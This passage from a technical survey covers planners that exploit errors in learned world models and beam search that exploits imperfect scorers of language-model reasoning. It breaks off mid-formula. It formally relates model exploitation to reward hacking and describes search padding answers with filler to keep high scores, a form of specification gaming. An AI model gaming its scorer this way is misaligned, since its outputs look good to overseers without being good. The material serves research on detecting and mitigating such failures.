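The world models in these cases are neural networks trained on recordings of actions and their results. A planner can simulate a long sequence of actions by feeding each prediction back into the model, compare many such sequences, and carry out only the best one. For this comparison, the planner uses the model as an internal estimate of what would happen in the real environment.

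### An agent that put out imaginary fireballs

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to play a scenario from the shooting game Doom. Monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs that the player has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An average score above 750 counts as solving the task.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a model to predict the next frame and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside the model. An evolutionary algorithm acted as the planner by trying many settings of the controller's 1,088 parameters and favouring those that kept the player alive longest.

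In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the model's monsters from firing at all during some games. It could also move so that fireballs vanished as they began to form, a trick that does not exist in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that the model had learned only an approximation of Doom and did not accurately track the number of monsters. The controller could also read the model's hidden state, which is like giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

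Their remedy was to make the model less predictable. It assigns probabilities to several possible next frames, and a setting called the temperature controls how randomly it picks among them. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and then tested it in the real game:

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
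| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |
| Best earlier entry on a public leaderboard | – | 820 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the agents survived almost to the time limit in the model but did slightly worse than random play in the real game. At a temperature of 1.15, the agent scored less than half as much in the model as those agents did, but it easily solved the real task. The goal and the training method stayed the same, so the difference came from the model.

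The controller does little exploiting at the lowest temperature, though, because the model's monsters never fire, whatever the agent does. Almost any controller gets a near-perfect score, so training has nothing to select for. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence that a search can find a model's errors, but Ha and Schmidhuber did not report how the result changed with the length of the search. Dharna and colleagues retell the case under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game".

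### The cross-entropy method

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how planners exploit errors in a learned world model. Their planners compute a new plan for each problem instead of training a controller. The main one is the cross-entropy method (CEM), which Reuven Rubinstein introduced in 1999 for general optimization problems.

Each problem comes with a picture of the goal. A network called an encoder turns images into lists of numbers, and the world model predicts how the list will change. The predicted cost of a plan is the distance between the list predicted for its end and the list for the goal picture. With the settings that Tian and colleagues used, CEM works as follows:

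1. It draws 300 sequences of 25 actions at random.
2. It uses the world model to predict where each sequence would end.
3. It keeps the 30 sequences with the lowest predicted cost.
4. It refits the random distribution to those 30, so that the next sequences it draws resemble them.
5. It repeats these steps until it has completed 30 iterations, then returns the average of the final distribution as its plan.

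The cross-entropy method (CEM) tries 9,000 action sequences in total. Each iteration starts from the highest-scoring sequences of the previous one, so the search moves toward sequences the model scores highly, including those it scores too highly by mistake.

### Longer searches, worse plans

Tian and colleagues used world models released by other groups and ran CEM's current plan in a simulator after every iteration. In the Wall task, an agent has to get through a door between two rooms. With the DINO-WM model, the success rate on 148 problems rose to 0.56 after 11 iterations, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60. The predicted cost still kept falling over the standard 30 iterations.

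They also calculated a true cost by applying the same distance measure to the image the simulator actually reached. On Wall, the true cost rose after iteration 11. Since both costs use the same measure, the growing gap between them must come from the model's predictions.

The decline was much smaller with a second model, LeWM. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, success fell from 0.68 at its peak to 0.64 after 30 iterations. On TwoRoom, another task with a door, it fell from 0.80 to 0.77.

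Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal and it doesn't. The name comes from adversarial examples, inputs that someone has optimized to fool a classifier. In their illustration, a mosaic of coloured blocks gets the label "tabby cat" with a probability of 0.99. For each planner, they counted the problems that its plan solved after at least one iteration, and how many of those the final plan failed:

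| Task | Planner | World model | Solved problems that the final plan failed | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI | DINO-WM | 75 of 111 | 68% |
| Wall | CEM | DINO-WM | 64 of 122 | 52% |
| Wall | MPPI | JEPA-WM | 35 of 110 | 32% |
| Wall | CEM | JEPA-WM | 15 of 104 | 14% |
| Reacher | CEM | LeWM | 64 of 137 | 47% |
| Cube | MPPI | LeWM | 25 of 151 | 17% |
| Cube | CEM | LeWM | 25 of 152 | 16% |
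| TwoRoom | MPPI | LeWM | 13 of 185 | 7% |
| TwoRoom | CEM | LeWM | 12 of 165 | 7% |
| PushT | CEM | LeWM | 15 of 178 | 8% |
| PushT | CEM | JEPA-WM | 3 of 48 | 6% |
| PushT | CEM | DINO-WM | 0 of 46 | 0% |
| PointMaze | CEM | DINO-WM | 0 of 50 | 0% |

MPPI is a similar planner that averages all its samples, giving more weight to those that score better on the objective. In Reacher the agent controls a two-jointed arm, in PushT it pushes a T-shaped block, and in PointMaze it navigates a maze. Losses varied greatly by task, and CEM with DINO-WM lost 52% of its solved problems on Wall but none on PointMaze.

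These shares probably overstate the harm of a long search, because a plan that keeps changing may solve a problem once by luck. On Wall, CEM had a working plan at some point for 82% of problems, but no single iteration solved more than 56%. The fall from 56% to 39% does not depend on counting lucky solutions.

A standard benchmark can hide the problem. The released procedure for Wall stops each search after 10 iterations, before the plans get worse, and lets the agent plan again from wherever it ends up. With this procedure, CEM solves 88% of the tasks by its second plan.

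### Why the search finds the errors

Good plans tend to get a low predicted cost, but so do bad plans that the model rates too favourably. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026) notes that an optimizer repeatedly concentrates on action sequences that the model's errors happen to favour. This can happen in any search that selects among noisy scores.

Tian and colleagues measured this on Wall by executing 50 candidates from the same iteration. At iteration 10, the difference in true cost between two candidates was on average 85% of the difference in predicted cost. At iteration 20, it was only 44%, so by then CEM was choosing mostly on the model's errors.

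You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, prove a limit on how much this can cost:

true cost of the chosen plan − true cost of the best plan ≤ 2 × g

Here g is the largest gap between predicted and true cost among all the plans considered. The planner picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost, so that plan's predicted cost is no higher than that of the best plan, the one with the lowest true cost. Each prediction is off by at most g, so the chosen plan's true cost is at most 2g higher than the best plan's.

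Suppose the model correctly predicts a cost of 4 for the best plan, but predicts a cost of 2 for another plan whose true cost is 9. The planner picks the second plan, whose true cost is 5 higher than the best plan's. The largest prediction error, g, is 7, so the limit on this loss is 2g, or 14. Considering more plans can raise g but never lower it, which is one way a longer search can lead to a worse plan.

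Even an average error of zero on recorded data does not limit how wrong a model can be in other situations, and planners often propose actions that lead to those situations. In experiments by You, Zhang and colleagues, average error did not explain a 14-point spread in success between training runs.

Overestimating the best plan's cost can also do harm, because it can make the planner pass over that plan. The paper states that only underestimates do harm, but its own inequality has a second term for this overestimate.

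*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with gradient-based planning. This kind of planner calculates how a small change to each action would affect the predicted cost, adjusts all the actions to lower that cost, and repeats. In a maze task, the real error at the end of a plan fell from 25.3 to 23.0 over the first 10 adjustments but was 23.4 after 90, even though the predicted error kept falling.

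Liu and colleagues then used the same model to rank sets of eight plans. For action sequences from the recordings, its rankings correlated at 0.41 with the real results. For plans produced by gradient search, the correlation was −0.03, and the model picked the best of the eight 12.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. Part of this drop may have a simpler cause, since plans from the same search are probably more alike and therefore harder to rank.

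Another network, trained on the recordings to propose actions for a given goal, gave better results. Choosing the best of 100 proposals, without adjusting any of them, gave a real error of 20.2, lower than gradient search achieved at any length tested.

### Clipping actions and looking for novelty

Some of the adversarial plans on Wall use larger actions than any in the training data. Clipping every action to the range in that data lowered the share of solved problems that CEM lost on Wall from 52% to 37%, but on Cube the share stayed at 16%. Only 3% of the actions on Cube were out of range before clipping. The plans there combine ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicts, so no limit on individual actions would exclude them.

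Another idea is to reject plans whose predicted futures look unlike the training data. Tian and colleagues took problems that CEM had solved and tested whether several scores of this novelty could distinguish plans that still worked from plans that had stopped working. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the distance to the nearest training example scored 0.47 on Wall and 0.46 on Cube. The best of the other novelty scores reached 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on Cube, and the predicted cost scored 0.51 and 0.55.

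Novelty scores do badly because the planner has already optimized the predicted future to look like success, even though the planned actions would not produce it. On Wall, all but one of the adversarial plans had a predicted end state as close to the training data as a real image would be.

### The round-trip check

Tian and colleagues propose fixing this with a check that compares the planned actions with the predicted future. A small additional network takes two consecutive predicted situations and estimates which action would lead from the first to the second. If the planned action is very different from that estimate, the check penalizes the plan. They call this the round-trip check because it goes from actions to predictions and back.

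The world models they studied predict one situation for every block of five actions, and many different blocks lead to the same place. In an open room, for example, going left and then up ends where going up and then left does. The network therefore estimates only the sum of the five actions. For a plan with H blocks, the penalty is

r = (1/H) × sum over blocks of (estimated sum of actions − planned sum of actions)²

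and the planner minimizes the predicted cost plus λr, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model wrongly prefers an adversarial plan to a working one. The check reverses that preference if

λ × (r of the adversarial plan − r of the working plan) > predicted cost of the working plan − predicted cost of the adversarial plan

The penalty therefore doesn't have to identify every bad plan. It only has to outweigh the model's mistaken preference. These are the success rates of the final plan, without replanning:

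| Method | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, 30 iterations | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| CEM, three times as many candidates | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| CEM, 60 iterations | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| CEM, stopped at an iteration chosen on separate problems | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| CEM with clipped actions | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| CEM with the round-trip check, 30 iterations | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
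| CEM with the round-trip check, 60 iterations | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

On Wall, the check nearly doubled the success rate and lowered the share of solved problems lost from 52% to 10%. It added at most 3.1% to the planning time. With MPPI and the JEPA-WM model on Wall, the success rate rose from 0.56 to 0.94. The gains were smaller when the agent could replan, with success rising from 0.70 to 0.81 on Cube and only from 0.88 to 0.89 on Wall.

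When a planner rarely lost solved problems, the check did not significantly improve success and may have reduced it. Success fell from 1.00 to 0.92 on PointMaze, and from 0.67 to 0.52 on PushT with JEPA-WM. On Reacher, where CEM lost 47% of its solved problems, the check raised success only from 0.37 to 0.41. The arm's joints respond to forces in a more complicated way, so the sum of five actions is less informative.

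With the check, doubling the number of iterations on Wall reduced success from 0.76 to 0.65. The check is itself an estimate, and a long enough search may exploit its errors too.

### Training the model on the planner's own plans

If a model is wrong about the plans that a search proposes, one could train it on those plans. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* and called it Online World Modeling. Many times over, they ran a gradient-based planner, carried out its plans in a simulator, added the actual outcomes to the training data, and retrained the model.

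Retraining mostly failed to improve success rates, which stayed at 76% on PushT and 80% on Wall. On PointMaze, success rose from 68% to 88%, still below the 92% that CEM reached with the original model. Retraining also failed to shrink the gap between the model's predicted cost and the cost in the simulator.

Agrawal and colleagues got much better results with a different kind of training. They slightly changed the actions and situations in recorded examples, in the direction that most increased the model's error, and trained the model to predict the original outcome anyway. The gradient-based planner then solved 92% of PushT problems, 96% of Wall problems and 98% of PointMaze problems.

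They conclude that missing data was not the main cause. They think the predicted cost changed too erratically as the actions changed, which left many poor plans where gradient search could get stuck, and that the second method made the predicted cost change more smoothly. Another possibility is that each round of retraining corrected some errors while the planner found others.

Agrawal and colleagues found almost no gap between predicted and real cost for CEM on PointMaze, and suggested that sampling makes CEM more robust than gradient search. Tian and colleagues likewise found that CEM lost none of the problems it had solved on PointMaze, but their results on Wall and Reacher show that this robustness does not extend to every task.

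### Is model exploitation a form of reward hacking?

An agent that puts out imaginary fireballs by exploiting errors in its world model looks much like one that games a badly written reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines both behaviors precisely, then proves that model exploitation can be restated as reward gaming, but not the reverse. Let J(π) be the expected total reward of policy π, with later rewards counting for less. J(π) depends on the reward function R and on the transition model T, which gives the probability of each next situation.

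Two transition models T and T′ are exploitable if, for the same reward function, some pair of policies π and π′ satisfies

J(π) > J(π′) under T, and J(π′) > J(π) under T′

If two policies rank in the opposite order under a learned model T′ than in the real environment T, a planner that relies on T′ will prefer the worse policy. Two reward functions R and R′ are hackable if replacing R with R′ in a single environment causes the same reversal.

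To restate a case of exploitation as hacking, one constructs a suitable R′. Let F(π) list how often policy π takes each action in each situation in the real environment, again with later steps counting for less. The total reward is then the sum of each count times its reward. Now define

R′ = F(π′) − F(π)

R′ rewards whatever the worse policy does more often. Under R′, the worse policy outscores the better one by the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. That sum is positive because two policies that receive different amounts of reward in the real environment must have different counts.

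For example, suppose the better policy goes through a door once, the worse one hits a wall once, and they are otherwise the same. R′ gives a reward of 1 for hitting the wall and −1 for using the door, so the worse policy gets 2 more reward than the better one.

The reverse does not hold. Suppose R gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent presses a red button, in any state, and R′ does the same for a blue button. R and R′ rank the policy that always presses red and the policy that always presses blue in opposite orders, so they are hackable. But no mistake about where the buttons lead could make the blue policy look better under R, because that policy gets zero reward from R wherever the buttons lead.

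The theorem does not imply that the objective is responsible for model exploitation. Nobody specified R′ as the target, and one can construct it only after finding a pair of policies that the model ranks wrongly. An adversarial plan also does badly on the real objective, so it exploits the planner's own estimate rather than the objective.

The paper proves that exploitation is hard to rule out. If the available policies include every slight variation of at least one policy, two transition models that rank any two policies differently must also rank some pair in opposite orders, unless one model rates all policies equally. This holds even if all the policies are close to optimal. The theorem does not guarantee that a planner will find such a pair.

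Small reversals may not matter, so the paper also calculates how far ahead one can plan before large ones become possible. Let δ be the model's largest error about the probabilities for any single step, from 0 to 1, and let ε be the largest reversal that the designer will tolerate. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the safe horizon is

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, H is 11 steps. Making the model a hundred times more accurate, with δ = 0.0001, extends H only to 101 steps. In chess, a longer horizon stopped the pointless sacrifices, but here it lets the model's errors accumulate over more steps. The Wall experiments lengthened the search in a different way, by increasing the number of iterations while keeping every plan at 25 actions.

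### How much of the fault is the model's?

A plan that exactly optimized the stated goal would go through the door, so the failures on Wall come from the planner, not the objective. The planner's model is wrong, and its search runs long enough to exploit the model's errors. One can test these two faults separately.

Tian and colleagues traced the model's error on Wall to mislabelled training data. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but in the stored positions it moves only one. The model learned from both and predicted only half the agent's actual change in position for each action. The adversarial plans used actions that were too large. The model predicted that these actions would move the agent the right distance, but in the simulator they moved it too far.

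After Tian and colleagues retrained the model on corrected positions, the same 30 iterations of CEM solved 82% of the problems. When they retrained it on the original labels instead, CEM solved only 42% of a sample of 50 problems, so the extra training alone did not cause the improvement.

With the faulty model and the full search, CEM failed 61% of the Wall problems. Correcting the model cut the failure rate by 43 percentage points, or about 70%. Stopping the search early with the faulty model cut it by 17 points, or about 28%. These reductions overlap and should not be added, because the long search did little harm once the model was correct. With corrected labels, the final plan failed only 5% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

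The label error explains the most dramatic case, but it cannot explain the problems that CEM lost on Reacher or Cube, because those tasks use different data. Nobody has traced the cause of those losses as precisely.

Some failures come from neither the predictions nor the length of the search. You, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*, replaced LeWM's predictions with the true simulator and left the rest of CEM unchanged. They also tried a different measure of distance. The usual one is the straight-line distance between two encoded images, which can be short even when a wall separates the places they show. The new one links each recorded image to the most similar others and measures the shortest route through these links. For the most distant goals, the success rates on 100 problems per task were:

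| Task | Straight-line distance, learned model | Straight-line distance, simulator | Linked distance, learned model | Linked distance, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 24% | 19% | 94% | 100% |
| Cube | 31% | 38% | 50% | 74% |
| PushT | 14% | 13% | 28% | 36% |

On TwoRoom, when CEM used the straight-line distance, success was slightly lower with perfect predictions than with the model's. The model's errors may therefore have partly protected CEM from a bad measure, as search errors did in translation. With the straight-line distance, giving CEM four times as many candidates raised success by at most 3.2 points on any task.

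These benchmarks count a problem as solved when the agent reaches the goal, so the distance between encoded images is another internal estimate, like the piece count in chess. If an engineer made that distance the target, the failures on TwoRoom with a perfect simulator would come from the objective.

In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) separated errors in the predictions from errors in the distance measure by ranking the same 300 candidate plans by their predicted outcomes and by their real ones. On PushT, using the real outcomes raised the correlation with physical success from 0.193 to 0.631, so the predictions had lost much of the information needed to rank the plans. On Cube, the correlation stayed near zero either way, so the problem was the distance measure. But the candidates came from the last iteration of CEM, when the plans may be too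 similar for any measure to rank well. Perfect predictions did help CEM somewhat on Cube in the experiment by You, Tao and colleagues, possibly because they improved the earlier iterations.

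## Search over language-model reasoning guided by an imperfect scorer

The planners in the robot and maze tasks relied on forecasts of what their actions would do. A language model that writes out its reasoning needs no such forecast, because adding a step to a text gives a longer text. The hard part is judging an unfinished argument. Programs that search through lines of reasoning use a scorer for this, and an inaccurate score can mislead the search even when there is no forecasting error.

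### Scoring half-finished answers

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used a common type of scorer called a process reward model. A language model first wrote solutions to maths problems with known answers. It then finished the problem many times from each step of a solution, and the share of correct finishes became the label for that step. A network learned to predict this share from the text alone. A score of 0.6 is therefore a prediction that the language model would reach the right answer from that step six times in ten.

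Snell and colleagues first tried a scorer trained on human ratings of each step, but even best-of-N easily exploited it. They suspect this was because the rated solutions came from GPT-4, while their own came from PaLM 2.

With a budget of 16 candidates, one version of their beam search works as follows:

1. The language model writes 16 possible first steps.
2. The scorer rates them, and the search keeps the best four.
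3. The language model writes four continuations of each, which makes 16 candidates again.
4. The search repeats the second and third steps until the solutions are complete, or for at most 40 rounds.

It then adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same final answer and returns the answer with the highest total. Best-of-N can use the same scorer, but only on complete solutions. Beam search uses the scorer's ratings in every round, so it has many more chances to act on a scoring mistake.

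Some scorers require fewer resources. One is perplexity, which measures how well the language model predicts a text, with a lower number meaning more confidence. Another is a second language model that scores each partial answer out of 100.

In all the maths experiments below, the objective is a correct final answer and the scorer is an internal estimate, so any failure caused by relying on the scorer is optimizer-driven.

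### Why the highest score is usually too high

Suppose each score equals the candidate's true quality plus a random error drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The highest of n scores will, on average, overstate its candidate's quality, because a candidate is more likely to come first when its error is positive.

The size of this bias follows from a short calculation. For large t, the chance that one error exceeds t is roughly exp(−t²/2σ²). Among n candidates, the expected number of errors above t is therefore about

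n × exp(−t²/2σ²)

This number falls to 1 when t = σ√(2 log n), so the largest error is typically about that size. For 100 equally good candidates, the formula gives 3.0σ, while the exact average is 2.5σ. The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates, and for 10,000 the formula gives 4.3σ.

Dalal and colleagues use this bias to calculate how many candidates a search can usefully compare. In their model, one candidate is correct and the other n − 1 are wrong, and the correct one is better by Δ. The correct candidate's score has no bias, because it is a single draw. The best score among the wrong candidates has a bias of about σ√(2 log(n − 1)). When that bias reaches Δ, the best wrong candidate scores as high on average as the correct one. Solving for n gives the limit:

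n = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

In their experiments, a beam of width k writes k continuations of each partial answer, so it compares k² candidates at each step.

| Δ/σ | Limit on candidates | Largest beam width within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 |

By this formula, a better scorer helps much more than a wider beam. Improving the scorer enough to raise Δ/σ from 2 to 3 lets the search use about 11 times as many candidates.

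Dalal and colleagues describe the limit as cautious. Real pools often contain several correct candidates, and a beam that keeps k candidates loses the correct one only if at least k wrong ones score higher. The approximation for the bias also makes the limit stricter. If Δ/σ is 2, using the exact average of the highest error instead raises the limit from 8 candidates to about 28.

### One search, two scorers

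To test the idea, Dalal and colleagues ran the same beam search with two different scorers. They used 5,975 questions from ten subjects, including maths, medicine and logic, and three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One scorer was the language model's own perplexity. The other was a process reward model trained on maths. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Scorer | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
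|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Perplexity | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama | Perplexity | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Mistral | Perplexity | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| Qwen | Trained scorer | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama | Trained scorer | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral | Trained scorer | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

At width 1 the program takes whatever step the model writes and never uses the scorer. When the width increased to 4, Llama lost 5.4 points with perplexity as the scorer, and Mistral gained 8.9 points with the trained scorer. Both halves of the table used the same search and language models, so the scorer must account for the difference.

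The losses are less certain than they appear in the table. Llama's result at width 4 has a standard error of 3.4 points. If the two results are independent, its loss is only about 1.5 times the standard error of the difference. The gains with the trained scorer are about twice their standard errors. Dalal and colleagues could not test widths above 4 because a single subject at that width took about a week on one processor.

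The experiment also doesn't test the formula for the limit, because nobody measured Δ or σ for either scorer. Dalal and colleagues inferred from the results that perplexity has a limit of about two candidates and the trained scorer a limit of at least 16. They recommend comparing widths 1 and 2 on a small set of questions before running a wider search.

### Overestimation alone does not make the choice worse

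A search can overestimate its chosen candidate and still choose well. If all the errors are independent and equally large, the top-scoring candidate is on average at least as good as one picked at random from the same pool.

Whenever a worse candidate comes first, swapping its error with a better candidate's would put the better one first. The swapped errors were just as likely to occur, so a better candidate is always at least as likely to win as a worse one. Choosing by score therefore cannot lower the average quality.

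The limit compares average scores and doesn't directly measure how good the chosen candidate is. With Δ = σ, it allows only 2.6 candidates, but even with 16, the correct one still ranks first 26% of the time, compared with 6% for a random draw. Dalal and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the chance of a wrong choice, but at the limit this bound is 100%, so it rules nothing out. Searching beyond the limit is unreliable, though not harmful under these assumptions.

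Harm requires errors of a different kind. Suppose one good candidate has a true value of 1, and the scorer always rates it exactly 1. Another m candidates are bad, with a true value of 0, and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2. Every score is still correct on average. The good candidate wins only if all m bad ones score below 1. Each does so with probability 0.69, so the good candidate wins with probability 0.69^m.

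| Bad candidates | Good one has the top score | Good one wins a random draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 16 | 0.003 | 0.06 |

The scorer helps when there are up to four bad candidates, but with five or more it would be better to ignore it. Real scorers may well have unequal errors like these, because a network is usually more accurate on text that resembles its training data. An ordinary correct step would then get a fairly accurate score, while the scores of strange steps would vary widely and some would be very high.

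Correlated errors can do the same damage even when they are all the same size. Suppose three correct candidates are rewordings of the same step and so share one error, while three wrong candidates each have their own. If the correct candidates are better by half a standard deviation of the error, one of them ranks first only 39% of the time, compared with 50% for a random draw. This happens because the wrong candidates have three chances at a large overestimate and the correct ones have only one.

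Some errors are also systematic. Perplexity rewards predictable text, which can be repetitive or follow a common but wrong line of argument. Wider search finds more of that text.

This may explain the losses with perplexity better than random noise does. In the biology questions, Dalal and colleagues found that the two best scores differed by less than 0.1 in 44.3% of Mistral's 2,770 selections, and they describe such choices as coin flips. But choosing at random between two candidates should leave accuracy roughly unchanged, whereas Mistral's fell from 63.0% at width 1 to 59.7% at width 4.

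They also examined 25 cases where width 1 gave the right answer and width 4 a wrong one, and the wrong answer scored better in all of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a wider search usually finds better-scoring answers, whether right or wrong.

The distinction affects which repairs can work. Dalal and colleagues suggest subtracting the estimated bias from the best score, though they have not tested this. If all the candidates in a pool have errors of the same size, they all get the same correction. The search would then still choose the same answer, but with a less biased estimate of how good it is.

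### Beam search against best-of-N

Snell and colleagues compared beam search with best-of-N on 500 competition maths problems. They gave both methods the same scorer and the same budget, up to 256 solutions per problem. Beam search did much better at small budgets. As the budget grew, its lead shrank, and it often ended up doing worse than best-of-N.

The results also depended on the problem's difficulty. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five levels by how often the language model solved them in 2,048 attempts. On the two easiest levels, beam search got worse as its budget grew, while best-of-N did not. On the third and fourth levels, beam search consistently outperformed best-of-N. On the hardest level, neither method made much progress.

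Beam search has a clear advantage on long problems, because best-of-N has to sample a complete solution in which every step is right. If the model gets each step right 80% of the time, about one in 87 of its 20-step solutions will be entirely correct, and about one in 70,000 of its 50-step solutions. Beam search can find good steps one at a time, provided the scorer rates each one highly enough to keep it.

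On easy problems, most candidates are already on the way to the right answer. They differ little in quality, so a higher score is more likely to come from an irrelevant feature of the text. Snell and colleagues give a similar explanation and call the decline a sign of over-optimization.

Some of beam search's solutions suggest what those features are. In one problem, 4 daps equal 7 yaps and 5 yaps equal 3 baps, and the question is how many daps equal 42 baps. The solution correctly reached 40, with a score of 0.92. It then kept repeating lines such as "And we're done!" and "And that is our final answer", most of which scored about 0.9. Other solutions had only one or two steps.

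The repeated lines did no harm in that problem, and their high scores were reasonable because the solution had already reached the right answer. But they suggest how a search could fail before it reaches the answer. A line that adds nothing to the solution leaves the score roughly unchanged, while a real step might contain a mistake and lower it. If the scorer rates an unfinished solution too highly, the search can keep that rating by adding filler, which would be specification gaming by the planner.

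Snell and colleagues also tried lookahead, in which the language model continued each candidate step for up to three more steps and the scorer rated the candidate by the result. Lookahead generally did worse than the other methods with the same compute, although it should rate steps more accurately. They offer two explanations, which the comparison doesn't separate. One is that a stronger search exploits the scorer more. The other is that three extra steps quadruple the compute needed for each candidate, so the search can consider only a quarter as many.

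Over-optimization can also make text longer. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) used direct preference optimization to train a model to summarize Reddit posts. This method uses pairs of answers and makes the one people preferred relatively more likely. They show that the trained model's probabilities behave like a learned reward, so a beam search for probable text also searches for high reward.

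With five beams, GPT-4 preferred the summaries to the ones people had preferred 10–15% more often. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and won less often, even though GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. In translation, wide beams had made the output too short. The search procedure was much the same in both cases, so the score probably determines whether the output becomes too long or too short. It is also less clear that the planner caused the problem with the summaries, because the learned reward is arguably the objective. Settling that would require finding the highest-scoring summary and checking whether it is too long.

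A bigger search doesn't always make things worse. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports on beam search guided by a language-model judge, which scored each partial answer by how good the complete response might become. The search kept one, two or five partial answers from pools of 4, 8 and 20. Larger budgets improved the results in every setting. For Llama-3.1-8B on a set of science questions, beam search did worse than letting the model answer without search, but mainly at the smaller budgets. If there were a limit on useful width, we would expect more harm at the larger budgets instead.

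### A search that fails with perfect scores

All the failures so far involve a scorer that makes mistakes. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) constructs an example in which beam search fails even though every score is exact.

Suppose an answer is a string of 20 bits, and the language model chooses each bit by tossing a fair coin. The rewards are:

- 1 if the string starts with 0 and its last ten bits are all 0
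- 1/512 if the string starts with 1
- 0 otherwise

The score of a partial answer is the average reward it would earn if the language model finished it. Snell and colleagues trained their scorer to predict this quantity, but here the score is exact.

A partial answer that starts with 0 has a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending in ten zeros, so its score is 1/1,024. One that starts with 1 is certain to earn 1/512, so its score is twice as high. The rest of the first ten bits don't affect either score. All 512 ten-bit strings that start with 1 therefore score higher than any that start with 0. By the tenth bit, a beam of width 512 or less has dropped every string that starts with 0. It returns an answer worth 1/512, although the best answer is worth 1.

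For strings of H bits, the same thing happens at any width up to 2^(H/2 − 1), which is more than 500 trillion when H is 100.

The program does much better if it uses the same scores but picks each bit at random, with a probability proportional to the bit's score. It then starts with 0 one time in three. In the second half of the string, a 1 would bring the score to zero, so the program never picks it. It therefore earns the full reward in a third of its attempts.

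The scores exactly measure how well the language model would do on average if it continued alone, but the planner should use a score for how well it could do if it kept choosing carefully. If the score were the best reward still reachable, strings that start with 0 would score 1, and even a beam of width 1 would find the optimum. That score is hard to obtain in practice because the best completion may be too rare to appear even when the model is sampled many times, which is enough to estimate an average.

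Exact average scores can explain why beam search loses to another method, but not why Llama did worse with a beam than without one. With exact scores, some continuation is always at least as good as the average, so a beam that considers every next bit never lowers its best score. In the example, the language model averages about 0.0015 without search, and beam search gets 0.0020.

Small errors can also build up over a long text. In another example, the language model picks each letter from a, b and c at random, and the goal is to produce random strings that contain no c. The scorer is exact, except that it adds 10% to the score of any string ending in a. A program that picks letters in proportion to their scores then writes a about 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The excess is hard to notice in 100 letters, but in 10,000 letters it is nearly five times the normal random variation. Every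 string still avoids c, so the error changes the mix of outputs but doesn't break the rule.

Rohatgi and colleagues let the program erase its latest step with some probability and try again. They prove that, for a broad class of errors, this keeps the errors from building up as the answer gets longer. Ordinary beam search can't do this because it never returns to a partial answer it has dropped.

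### Keeping a more varied beam

The most direct fix is to train a better scorer. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) trains one on labels for both individual steps and final answers. In the experiments, the search kept four partial solutions and generated 4, 8 or 12 continuations of each. With 12 continuations and the larger of two scorer sizes, the new scorer beat one trained only on final answers by 4.9% on each of two maths tests. A scorer trained on pseudo-labels (guesses used in place of real step labels) did much worse, and its results varied more with the number of continuations.

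In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (August 2026), Joo and Klabjan proposed a repair that leaves the scorer unchanged and changes which candidates the beam keeps. Their analysis starts with a search that keeps only one candidate. More candidates make it more likely that at least one can still lead to the right answer, but they also add wrong candidates that might score highly by chance. Which effect is larger depends on how often the language model writes a good step.

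The risk also grows with the length of a solution, since the search cannot recover a good path after dropping it. If the chance of losing every good path is at least 5% at each step, the search still has a good path after 20 steps at most 36% of the time. For this result, Joo and Klabjan assume that the random errors are independent and equally large at any one step. The result therefore shows that the search will often fail, but not that it will do worse than a random choice.

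The repair itself deals with correlated errors. If the scorer overrates one wrong idea, it probably overrates every rewording of that idea, and an ordinary beam may fill up with them. Joo and Klabjan therefore choose the group of candidates with the highest value of

total score − B × √(sum of similarities)

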